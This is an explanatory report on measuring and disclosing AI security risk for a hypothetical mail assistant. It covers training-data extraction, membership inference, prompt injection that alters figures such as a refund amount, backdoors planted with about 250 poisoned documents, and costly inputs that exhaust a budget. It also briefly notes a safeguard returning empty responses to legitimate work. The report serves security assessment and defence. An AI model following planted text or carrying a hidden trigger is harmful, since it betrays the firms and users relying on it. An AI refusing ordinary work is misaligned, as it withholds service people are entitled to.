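A model can also reveal its training data. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. This proves that such leaks can happen, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular document will leak, because the researchers collected whatever the model produced. The mail assistant carries this risk only if the provider trains its models on the firm's mail, which the firm can prohibit in the contract.

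Attackers can also use queries to copy the model. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That is the cost of copying part of a model, so it can't be used to estimate how likely somebody is to steal a whole one. The provider would bear most of the loss from such a theft, although an attacker with a copy could use it to privately prepare attacks on the firm.

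Membership inference is a subtler leak, in which the attacker feeds a person's data to the model and uses details of the output to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, confirming that the person's record was included reveals a diagnosis.

Researchers used to report the average accuracy of these attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) argued that they should instead report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack identifies as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of people not in the data whom it wrongly identifies as members.

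An invented example shows why. An attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are in the training data.

| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Average accuracy | People identified correctly | People identified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50 | 9,990 |
| B | 5% | 0.01% | 52.5% | 5 | 10 |

Attack A has a higher average accuracy than Attack B, which does only slightly better than chance. But a third of Attack B's identifications are correct, which is enough for blackmail, compared with only one in 200 of Attack A's. A provider that reports only average accuracy would wrongly rank Attack A as the more serious threat.

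The true-positive rate is a probability and can replace the probability of success per attempt in the annual formula. The firm would still need to estimate how many people will try the attack.

### What differential privacy bounds

A provider can limit membership inference in advance by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. The guarantee is

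Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two training sets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on that record. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound set by ε fails.

If S is the set of results that lead an attacker to conclude that a record was in the training data, the guarantee becomes a limit on membership inference:

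true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

Unlike a test result, the limit also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is an upper bound, so a model with an ε of 8 may withstand every known attack, but the limit doesn't guarantee this.

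Differential privacy protects single records, and its guarantee gets weaker when a secret appears in several. If each email is one record and a client's name appears in 50 of them, an ε of 0.1 per email becomes an ε of 5 for the name. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent a model from learning general patterns, such as the salary that usually goes with a job title, or stop anyone from copying the model.

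Most importantly for the mail assistant, differential privacy protects only the training data. The assistant opens the firm's files after training, so differential privacy would not reduce the 0.42 expected leaks. A provider that advertises it as protection for customers' files should specify which files it covers.

### Actions and data that an attacker alters

An attacker can compromise integrity by giving an agent a new task, such as paying the attacker, or, less obviously, by corrupting the result of its original task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests the second kind of attack in 90 cases from office work, software projects and online marketplaces. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise it to $1,074.99. Zhang and colleagues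 count this as prompt injection even if the text contains no instruction, because the buyer has no authority to set the amount.

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models. A defence that restricts the agent's use of its tools lowered this only to 15.4%, because paying a refund is what the agent is supposed to do. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, attacks that stated a new objective succeeded 2.4% of the time, but false claims about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time.

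A filter that stops most attempts to steal files may therefore miss many attempts to change a figure. Staff may also miss a changed figure, because a wrong number in a familiar report looks less suspicious than a message to a strange address. The firm should estimate the failure rate of its other defences separately for each property. If those defences fail to stop 60% of alterations instead of 30%, the likelihood of at least one alteration in a year rises from 21% to 38%.

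Converting the 17.0% to a probability requires multiplying it by the chance that the user asks for a task that depends on the planted text. Zhang and colleagues paired every attack with such a task, but an attacker can't be sure that the user will ask for one. Suppose a false bank account in a supplier's email matters only if somebody asks the assistant to prepare a payment, and that this happens with 30% of such emails (an invented figure). The success rate per email is then 17.0% × 30%, or about 5%. None of the five models is among the strongest current ones, so a buyer should also ask for the results of the model it would use.

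Testers may also disagree about what counts as a breach of integrity, though there is seldom such doubt about a stolen file. Two reviewers independently checked 111 draft cases. They agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the result would be harmful, but only 84.7% of the time on whether it conflicted with the request or the record that should have settled the matter. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false claim of damage would have been an ordinary lie, and the AI system would have been right to report it.

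### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it, by planting documents in its training data. These can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on every model the researchers trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Under that assumption, poisoning the largest models would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

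The hidden behaviour in these experiments was to produce gibberish, so the attack broke integrity during training and availability in use. It may be harder to plant a more complex behaviour, such as leaking files, or to poison models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. This matters to the firm if it fine-tunes the assistant on its own mail, because an outsider could send the firm 250 emails, about 0.04% of the 600,000 it receives in a year. It is unknown whether 250 would be enough for this model.

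Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one email in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary emails has a 1% chance of including it. A poisoned model would therefore pass 99% of the time and a clean model would always pass, so passing lowers the odds of poisoning by only 1%. Repeating each email doesn't help, because a poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger. Red teams have the same difficulty unless they can guess the phrase or inspect the model and its training data.

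A success rate averaged over many attackers has little meaning here, because someone who knows the trigger may succeed nearly every time, while everyone else gains nothing from the backdoor. The likelihood of compromise therefore depends mainly on whether anyone has poisoned the model. The figure of 250 suggests that poisoning takes little effort, but it doesn't measure how likely it is that someone has done it.

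Differential privacy doesn't provide a useful limit either. It limits how much one training document can influence the model, but this limit weakens exponentially as an attacker adds more documents. With an ε of 0.1 per document, the guarantee still allows 250 documents to make a given result about 70 billion times as likely. Providers have to rely on other measures, such as controlling where training data comes from.

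### Slowdowns, costs and hours lost

Availability is a matter of degree, since a service can be slow for an hour or down for a week, whereas a leak either happens or doesn't. A tester therefore has to choose a measure, such as slowdown, cost or hours lost, and a buyer has to decide how much of it counts as a compromise.

Some inputs slow a model down without making its answers look wrong, so a test that checks only the answers would miss them. *OverThink* (2025) studied models that reason before answering and found that text planted in the documents they read made them up to 46 times slower, while their answers still fitted the question.

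A firm can use a measured slowdown to work out what it would take to stop the service, though the slowdown isn't itself a probability. Suppose the mail assistant costs one cent per email, or $500 a month for 50,000 emails, and the firm has capped its spending at $600 (these prices are invented). If an attacker can send emails that take 46 times as much processing, each one costs the firm 46 cents, and about 470 of them would use up the budget a week before the end of the month. It would take more than 21,000 ordinary emails to do the same, which the firm would be much more likely to notice.

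The firm could define a compromise of availability as losing the assistant for at least one working day. It would then estimate how many attackers a year will send enough costly emails to cause this. A higher spending cap reduces the likelihood of a stoppage but increases the possible bill, so the firm should estimate both.

Khodayari and colleagues measured disruption more directly, by having models summarise web pages that contained injected instructions. The highest compliance rate, 8%, was for pages in plain text. When the format preserved a page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Each rate is the probability that a single attempt spoils one summary. If the firm received 600 disruptive emails a year and 1% of them worked, it would lose about six summaries, which few people would consider an outage.

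An attacker may also provoke a safeguard into blocking legitimate work. The 61% rate of empty responses that Reco recorded for Claude Fable 5 is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure lost service. To measure that, a tester would give the assistant the same legitimate tasks with and without hostile text and compare how many it completes. In an invented example, if it completes 96% of them without the text and 71% with it, the firm loses about a quarter of the assistant's work whenever the text is present. Zhang and colleagues already record task completion separately from attack success, and more testers could do the same.

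The firm's 3% likelihood for availability is probably too low, because it comes from splitting an estimate for prompt injection. A costly email can exhaust the budget without the assistant following any instruction. If the firm expects 0.2 stoppages a year from costly emails (another invented figure), adding them to the 0.03 from prompt injection raises the likelihood to 21%. Backdoors also need a separate estimate.

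### How CVSS 4.0 treats the three properties

A buyer who asks about a particular weakness may get a severity score instead of a likelihood. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected. Besides these six ratings, five more describe how an attacker can exploit the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account or an action by a user.

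To turn these ratings into scores, FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared the groups, and the working group ranked and scored them based on the experts' judgements. The scores therefore represent expert opinion about which flaws are worse. NIST (2022) tested how well the previous version's formula captured the opinions of the people who maintain it, and found an average difference of 0.13 points. This close agreement does not show that the scores predict attacks.

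"CVSS is not a measure of risk," according to *Vulnerability Metrics* from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also warns against assessing risk using only the base score, the part of CVSS that describes the flaw itself.

One reason is that the rating for attack complexity is designed to exclude how much time or how many attempts an attack takes. Two flaws that expose the mail assistant's payroll files can therefore get the same score even if one attack works 1% of the time and the other 90%. The analyst also has to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly. A separate rating records whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published a way to do so, but not how many attackers there are.

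The single score also does not show which property is affected. If nothing else differs and no other system is affected, a flaw that exposes every file gets the same score as one that lets an attacker change every file or one that stops the service completely. A flaw is placed in a more severe group if it causes the loss of both confidentiality and integrity, but not if it causes the loss of availability and only one of the other two.

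A buyer can recover some of this information from the line of abbreviations that should come with each score, which lists all the ratings. The law firm can look there for a high loss of confidentiality, and the call centre for a high loss of availability. FIRST also lets users adjust the score by stating how important each property is to them. By default all three have high importance, and the National Vulnerability Database doesn't supply ratings for a particular organisation, so each firm has to make this adjustment itself.

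### OWASP's scoring system for AI

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP extends CVSS to agents. In version 0.8, from March 2026, an assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They include its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory between sessions. The formula is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if neither is true. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

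The idea behind the formula is reasonable, since the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts without supervision. But confidentiality, integrity and availability enter only through the CVSS score, and what the formula adds to that score makes their separate effects even harder to see. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, a malicious message crashes a chain of agents and corrupts data without exposing any secrets. In another, an attacker uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive, which exposes data but leaves the system running. The two examples score 9.4 and 9.3, and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent.

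The formula also pushes most scores towards the top of the scale. In the ten examples, CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them are "critical". The lowest is for an assistant that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers. None of the examples includes any effective protection, which would lower the scores.

The AIVSS formula doesn't use attack success rates, so its score isn't a likelihood. One of its ten features is how much the agent's behaviour varies between identical inputs, and more variation always raises the score, even if it makes an attack less reliable. Defences also have a limited effect on the score. If the mail assistant's firm improved its other defences so that they failed 0.3% of the time instead of 30%, its expected compromises would fall by 99%, from 0.6 to 0.006 a year, but the AIVSS score would fall by at most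 a third, to 0.67 of its original value. OWASP calls this limit provisional and intends to adjust it when it has data from real use.

OWASP warns that the scores only rank weaknesses. The step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average the scores of different weaknesses.

### What a weighted average loses

An earlier draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, rated the impact on confidentiality, integrity, availability and society from 0 to 1 and averaged the four ratings. An attack that exposes every secret and does nothing else scores 1/4, or 0.25. An attack that does medium damage (0.55) to both integrity and availability and exposes nothing scores (0.55 + 0.55)/4, or 0.275. Using this draft, the law firm would have rated the second attack as worse.

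The average then counted for 20% of the total score, with 30% for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and 50% for features specific to AI. With the values listed in the draft, the highest possible score is about 1.9 out of 10, so every weakness would be rated "low". The draft's example, a system with barely protected sensitive data and weak defences, scores 0.323 according to the draft, but about 0.23 when recalculated from the same inputs.

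Version 0.8 fixed the scale, but any average of severity ratings lets a low rating for one property cancel a high rating for another. The firm can combine the properties more sensibly in money, as FAIR does. Suppose a leak costs $200,000, an alteration $50,000 and a stoppage $10,000 (invented costs). Using the expected numbers from the split, the average loss is

0.42 × $200,000 + 0.24 × $50,000 + 0.03 × $10,000 = $96,300 a year

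The weights are now actual costs, and leaks account for 87% of the total. A call centre would enter a much higher cost for a stoppage and get a different result from the same expected numbers.

Even this sum doesn't distinguish many small losses from one that would bankrupt the firm. To avoid this, the firm can set a separate limit for each property and work out how many campaigns a year would reach it, as it did for the total. The results below use invented limits and keep p at 5% and c at 30%.

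| Property | Highest acceptable likelihood in a year | Campaigns a year that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 5% | 5 |
| Integrity | 10% | 18 |
| Availability | 20% | 298 |

The firm expects 40 campaigns a year, which is well above the limits for confidentiality and integrity and far below the limit for availability. It should therefore restrict which files the assistant can open and what it can change before paying for a backup service, although the last row leaves out stoppages caused by emails that take a lot of resources to process.

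## Telling users and buyers what the figures mean

The mail assistant's provider has a test result and the firm has a rough likelihood of compromise for the year, but the 200 people who use the assistant have neither. European law and standards partly determine what the provider and the firm have to pass on.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the law as amended to July 2026, the instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and the level that the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected level.

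Article 13 covers much of what a buyer needs. The tested level could be an attack success rate, and the circumstances are the assumptions behind that rate. But the article doesn't require a likelihood of compromise, a time period or a description of the attacker, and it mentions metrics only for accuracy. A provider could arguably comply by reporting a 5% attack success rate for ten attempts, or by naming a security test that the system passed.

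The European Commission's *Recital 74* urges providers to communicate expected performance clearly and without misleading statements. It also asks the Commission to work with the authorities responsible for measurement standards to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for AI. The recital gives part of the Act's reasoning, so it guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own.

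The duties in Article 13 don't apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one, on quality management. The law presumes that a provider who follows such a standard complies with the matching duty, so the future standard on cybersecurity may determine which figures buyers see.

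An ordinary mail assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm probably couldn't rely on Article 13 even after 2027. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that covers AI systems in general. It requires ("shall") developers to test every system they release, and operators, the firms that deploy the system, to test it again before use. But it only recommends ("should") that developers share their findings with operators. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in the standard's principle on testing without showing a buyer any results.

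The standard is stricter about threats that developers can't fix. Developers shall report these threats to operators, who shall tell end-users, and the message should describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. Prompt injection is one such threat, so the mail assistant's provider would have to tell the firm that a hostile email might take control of the assistant, and the firm would have to tell its 200 staff. Operators shall also explain the system's limitations and likely failures, and announce model changes in advance. After a major update, developers should test the system as if it were a new version.

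ETSI doesn't ask for a likelihood, a success rate or an interval either. A firm that wants these figures has to require them in its contract.

### What providers publish

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives much of the information a buyer would ask for. For each test, it states the number of scenarios and attempts, whether the safeguards against prompt injection were on, and how many requests went to an older model. It also notes when a tested configuration isn't on sale. For example, the browser results without safeguards describe a version of Claude Cowork that no customer can use, because the product always inspects incoming content for planted instructions.

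The card also breaks some results down by setting. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1's overall rate after 15 attempts was 1.0%, which combines 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it worked through software tools. The overall rate is wrong for both a mail assistant and an agent that clicks through websites. A buyer of the assistant would mostly want the 0.0% figure, and a buyer of the agent would want the 4.1% figure.

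The tables mark the best and second-best result in each column but give no intervals, and a note warns that the marks ignore the margin of error. The computer-use test shows why this matters. A trained attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The results below are for two models without extra safeguards.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
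| Fable 5.1 | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Opus 5 | 5 of 2,800 (0.18%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

Fable 5.1 looks more secure than Opus 5 if we count attempts, but less secure if we count scenarios. Anthropic says in the text that the difference in attempts can't be distinguished from noise. Intervals would have let readers see this themselves, since the 95% interval for 2 of 14 scenarios runs from about 2% to 43%.

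In one coding test of Sonnet 5 without step-by-step reasoning, attacks succeeded in four of 40 scenarios with the protective probes off and in seven with them on. Chance is a more likely explanation for the difference than the probes making the model less secure, but a reader needs a confidence interval to see that.

The card warns about untested attacks but doesn't estimate how much they would raise the rates, which would be hard to do honestly.

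OpenAI and Google have published less that a buyer can use. The GPT-5.6 results that TechRepublic described report direct attacks separately from those that arrive through tools, but the 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol is a single figure for a whole class of attacks. VentureBeat found no prompt injection figure that Google had published.

More disclosure doesn't guarantee that buyers will learn more. VentureBeat counted 212 pages in the card for Opus 4.6, and most people will know a document that long only through someone else's summary. The Decoder's optimistic headline about Opus 5 is one such summary, although the article below it included OpenAI's statement from December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Providers that don't want to leave the summary to others should put a short, careful one at the front.

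### The incentive to choose a flattering figure

Even a provider that reports only true figures has a wide choice. These four all describe the invented mail assistant.

| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 99% |
| Scenarios that withstood ten attempts | 95% |
| Scenarios that would withstand 100 attempts, by extrapolation | 88% |
| Chance that the firm gets through a year without a compromise by prompt injection | 47% |

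The last figure, an average likelihood of compromise of 53%, comes from the firm's simulation. A marketing department will choose the first figure, and it will prefer "99% of attacks failed" to "1% of attacks succeeded". Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that such wording affects consumers, who rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The effect was weaker among people who had tasted the meat. Buyers of an AI system seldom get such direct experience of its security, because a compromise may go unnoticed or happen only after years of use.

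Since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, economists have studied markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Ross Anderson applied the idea to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). If buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, he argued, they won't pay more for it, so makers have little reason to spend money on security. Publishing test results should help. In theory, once some sellers publish, the rest have to as well, because buyers will assume the worst about any that stay silent. But this works only if everyone reports the same measure. If each provider can choose its own attacker, number of attempts and unit of measurement, even a weak product can have an impressive figure.

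Providers sometimes publish unflattering figures. Anthropic reported the newer Shade attacker's 90.93% success rate against Opus 5 without probes, and said it would use this attacker for its main coding benchmark in future. This puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because a competitor that keeps an easier test will look safer to anyone who compares headline figures. Large buyers could reduce this disadvantage by asking all bidders for the same measure, such as the attack success rate at ten attempts on fresh scenarios.

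### Whether detail helps attackers

Some providers may object that detailed results help attackers choose where to strike, and this is partly true. An attacker who reads in the September card that the newer Shade beat Fable 5.1 only through the older model learns that it may be worth trying to get a request rerouted to that model. The rates by setting also suggest that graphical interfaces are the weakest point.

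Most of what a buyer needs is much less risky to publish than a working attack. An attacker can't learn how to write a successful attack email from the number of attempts, the size of the test, the interval and the state of the safeguards. Attackers can also buy the product and try it. Cryptographers have held since the 19th century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle applies only partly here, because a language model has no key, and a working attack that the provider can't quickly defend against is worth keeping secret.

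The provider can give different readers different amounts of detail. It can publish the counts, show the individual scenarios to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and withhold the text of working attacks until those attacks no longer work. For example, the mail assistant's provider could say publicly that attacks succeeded in three of 60 scenarios, and tell only its customers that one of the three involved forged invoices.

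### Grades and "nutrition labels"

Some companies offer buyers a grade instead of a set of figures. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, introduced a service that grades more than 40 models from A to F. Each model gets an overall grade and separate ratings for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The tests use at least 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial prompts.

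The service usefully applies one method to every model and updates the results monthly, so a grade doesn't stay in circulation for years. But it uses only 200 prompts. Even if all of them failed, the true success rate could still be up to 1.5% by the rule of three, and the bound would be higher for a single type of attack. The overall letter also mixes security with matters such as the clarity of licence terms, so a buyer worried about prompt injection should look at the security rating alone. A grade for a model also can't reflect what a particular firm has connected the model to.

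Securin's *A Radical Transparency Approach to AI Security* advertises "AI Risk Nutrition Labels" that show users "exactly what they can expect" from a model. The page refers readers to the company's blog for its methods and data. No security test can support the word "exactly". The comparison with food is also misleading, because a model's resistance depends on who attacks it and what they have learned, while the sugar content of a biscuit is fixed.

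A grade is easier to defend if it shows which tests a product has passed than if it is presented as a probability of compromise. Singapore's labels for smart home devices have four levels, and the fourth requires a penetration test. Buyers can look up what each level involves.

Some evidence suggests that labels influence buyers, though it comes from household devices. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people online the individual statements from a proposed privacy and security label. Participants generally understood which statements meant more risk, but lower risk didn't always make them more willing to buy, sometimes because the safer option seemed less convenient. In a 2023 study with 180 participants and incentives to answer truthfully, people were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy practices. Multi-factor authentication added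 the least to what they would pay, mainly because they found it a nuisance.

These labels described practices, such as whether the maker sells data, rather than the likelihood of an attack. The participants were also shopping for themselves. A procurement officer who has to justify a choice to others might pay more attention to a label, or rely on it too heavily because it makes the choice easy to defend.

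### Certificates and insurance

A certificate can affect a sale even if it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor checks that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its work. A provider could pass this audit with a product that attackers break in every scenario, as long as the provider had documented the problem and followed its own procedures. Buyers should therefore ask whether a certificate covers the company, the product or a particular version of it.

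Insurers have more reason to care about the figures, since they lose money if their estimates are too low, and test results can affect the terms of the policies they sell. For several years, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than agreed. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a similar policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a standard for agents that includes adversarial testing.

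Measuring performance is easier when failures are common. In an invented example, the mail assistant's provider promises compensation if attacks succeed in more than 10% of 60 fresh scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the true rate is still 5%, the provider would have to pay through bad luck about 3% of the time. If the rate has tripled to 15%, the test would fail to trigger compensation about 18% of the time. A fair contract would need a larger test and an independent tester to choose the scenarios.

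Pricing the insurance is harder still. The firm's average loss of $96,300 a year assumes 0.6 compromises, calculated from a single best guess for each input. The firm's simulation, which uses the full range of each input, gives an average of about 1.3 compromises a year, mainly because there could be far more than 40 campaigns. That raises the average loss to about $210,000, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its expenses. An insurer with thousands of customers could narrow the range by counting attacks on all of them, which no single firm can do.

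If one malicious email compromises every firm that uses the assistant, an insurer covering many of them will receive the claims together and can't rely on premiums from unaffected customers to pay them. This may help explain why some insurers prefer to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026. A firm should check whether its existing policies would pay for a leak caused by the assistant before it relies on insurance as a defence.

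### How people read risk figures

A provider that wants to avoid numbers might call a compromise "unlikely" or "rare", but readers interpret such words very differently. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told 120 patients on cholesterol drugs about a possible side effect, using either a word or a number. EU guidance defines "common" as 1% to 10% and "rare" as under 0.1%. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who saw a number. For pancreatitis, described as "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

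In that study the words made people overestimate the risk, but words can also make people underestimate a probability. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as at least 90%. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning. A statement about the mail assistant can therefore use a word such as "likely" if it gives the number beside it.

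Percentages also confuse people if it isn't clear what they are percentages of. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. It means that it rains on three in ten days with such a forecast, but a majority chose that answer only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, more people thought it would rain for 30% of the day than chose the correct answer. Readers could similarly take "a 1% attack success rate" as a share of emails, attacks, customers or days.

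Counts of concrete cases help readers keep track of what a figure refers to. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems about the meaning of a positive medical test. The doctors reasoned correctly 10% of the time when the information came as probabilities, and 46% of the time when it came as natural frequencies, which are counts such as "eight of every 1,000 patients". A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found success rates of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The improvement is large, but most people still get such problems wrong.

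Most of the warnings that the mail assistant's users see could be false, even from a filter that catches most hostile emails. Suppose the filter catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (invented rates). If 400 of the 600,000 emails that arrive in a year are hostile, the filter flags 360 hostile emails and about 6,000 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 18 is correct. Many people would instead assume that a flagged email is probably hostile. Staff who know the true rate in advance are less likely to feel misled by false alarms, though they may also start to ignore the warnings.

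Providers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. The best evidence on this comes from van der Bles and colleagues (2020), who ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, using figures such as the unemployment rate. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. However, the ranges in these experiments were much narrower than the firm's 10% to 99%. Readers may reasonably ask what use an estimate with such a wide range is, so the firm should tell them which decision it supports.

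### The problem with risk matrices

Many firms report risks to managers in a coloured grid, with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can typically compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks correctly and unambiguously. It can give very different risks the same rating and can rank the smaller of two risks higher. When more frequent risks tend to be less severe, as is common in security, decisions based on the grid can be worse than random ones.

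An invented grid for the mail assistant shows how this happens. Likelihoods under 20% a year count as "low" and those from 20% to 50% as "medium". Losses from $20,000 to $100,000 count as "medium".

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Place in the grid | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered invoice | 21% | $21,000 | Medium likelihood, medium loss | $4,410 |
| Leaked contract | 19% | $99,000 | Low likelihood, medium loss | $18,810 |

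The grid ranks the invoice above the contract, although the contract costs the firm four times as much in an average year. The mail assistant's overall likelihood is estimated at anywhere from 10% to 99%, so it could belong in any band, and managers who see only the colour won't know that someone had to choose it. A firm can keep the grid for presentation, but it should rank its risks by the underlying figures.

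### Two statements about the mail assistant

A provider might advertise its mail assistant as "99% secure." The 99% is the share of attack attempts that failed in the test, but most readers will probably take it as the chance of staying safe. The statement leaves out the number of attempts, the period, the kind of harm and any steps the buyer could take.

Both the provider and the firm need to contribute to a better statement, because the provider knows the test and only the firm knows its own defences. In the example below, the provider writes the first paragraph and the firm writes the rest. All names, dates and figures are invented.

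> In November 2026, the provider tested version 4.2 of the mail assistant with its built-in safeguards on. Testers hid instructions in emails in 60 scenarios, made ten attempts at each, and succeeded at least once in three scenarios (5%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 14%). They did not test calendar invitations or emails designed to run up costs. We estimate a 53% likelihood that hidden instructions in an email will cause at least one compromise between 1 December 2026 and 30 November 2027, which means we would expect this at about 53 of 100 firms like ours. The figure could be as low as 10% or as high as 99%, mainly because we don't know how many attackers will try. We assume between 10 and 200 a year, each sending about ten emails, and we assume that our other defences fail to stop 10% to 50% of successful attacks. New kinds of attack would raise the figure. The likelihood is about 44% for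 a leak of files, about 31% for an altered message or record, and about 23% for losing the assistant for at least a working day. The 23% is largely a guess and comes mostly from emails designed to run up costs, which the 53% leaves out. We could make leaks through the assistant very unlikely by preventing it from sending anything outside the firm. If our other defences failed a third as often, the 53% would fall to about 28%. This statement expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the model, safeguards or tools, or if somebody publishes a successful attack on a similar product.

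The likelihoods for leaks and alterations are averages over the full ranges in the simulation, which makes them higher than the 34% and 21% calculated from single best guesses. The statement expires before the year is over because the firm expects the product to change. The firm would make a new estimate in May for the following twelve months.

The statement is about 300 words, which is too long for a product page, but an engineer would need more detail. Each of its three kinds of intended reader would use a different part.

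A consumer with a similar assistant at home can't test a mail filter or estimate how many attackers to expect, so most of the assumptions are useless to them. They need to know what can happen and which settings to change. The provider could write: "A stranger's email can contain hidden instructions that this assistant may follow. Testers got it to do so with 3 of 60 kinds of attack. Keep 'ask before sending to new addresses' switched on, and don't connect the assistant to your bank." The default settings matter more than the wording. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a warning to "check everything carefully" would protect few users. The provider should make the safest option the default and use the statement to explain what users give up if they turn it off.

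The first paragraph is the most useful one for the procurement officer, who has to compare suppliers. The 53% depends on the firm's own attackers and defences, which will be much the same whichever assistant it buys. The officer should get the success rate at ten attempts, with its interval, from every bidder and run each one through the firm's calculation using the same assumptions. An interval of 1% to 14% will often overlap with a competitor's, in which case the officer can reasonably choose on price or the quality of the safeguards.

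The officer can also use the contract to fill gaps in the rules. It can require the provider to share the results for each scenario, which ETSI only recommends, and to give notice before changing the model. It can also require a new test after every major update, and let the firm leave without penalty if the provider refuses or if the success rate rises above an agreed level. The contract should also include the expiry date so that it isn't forgotten.

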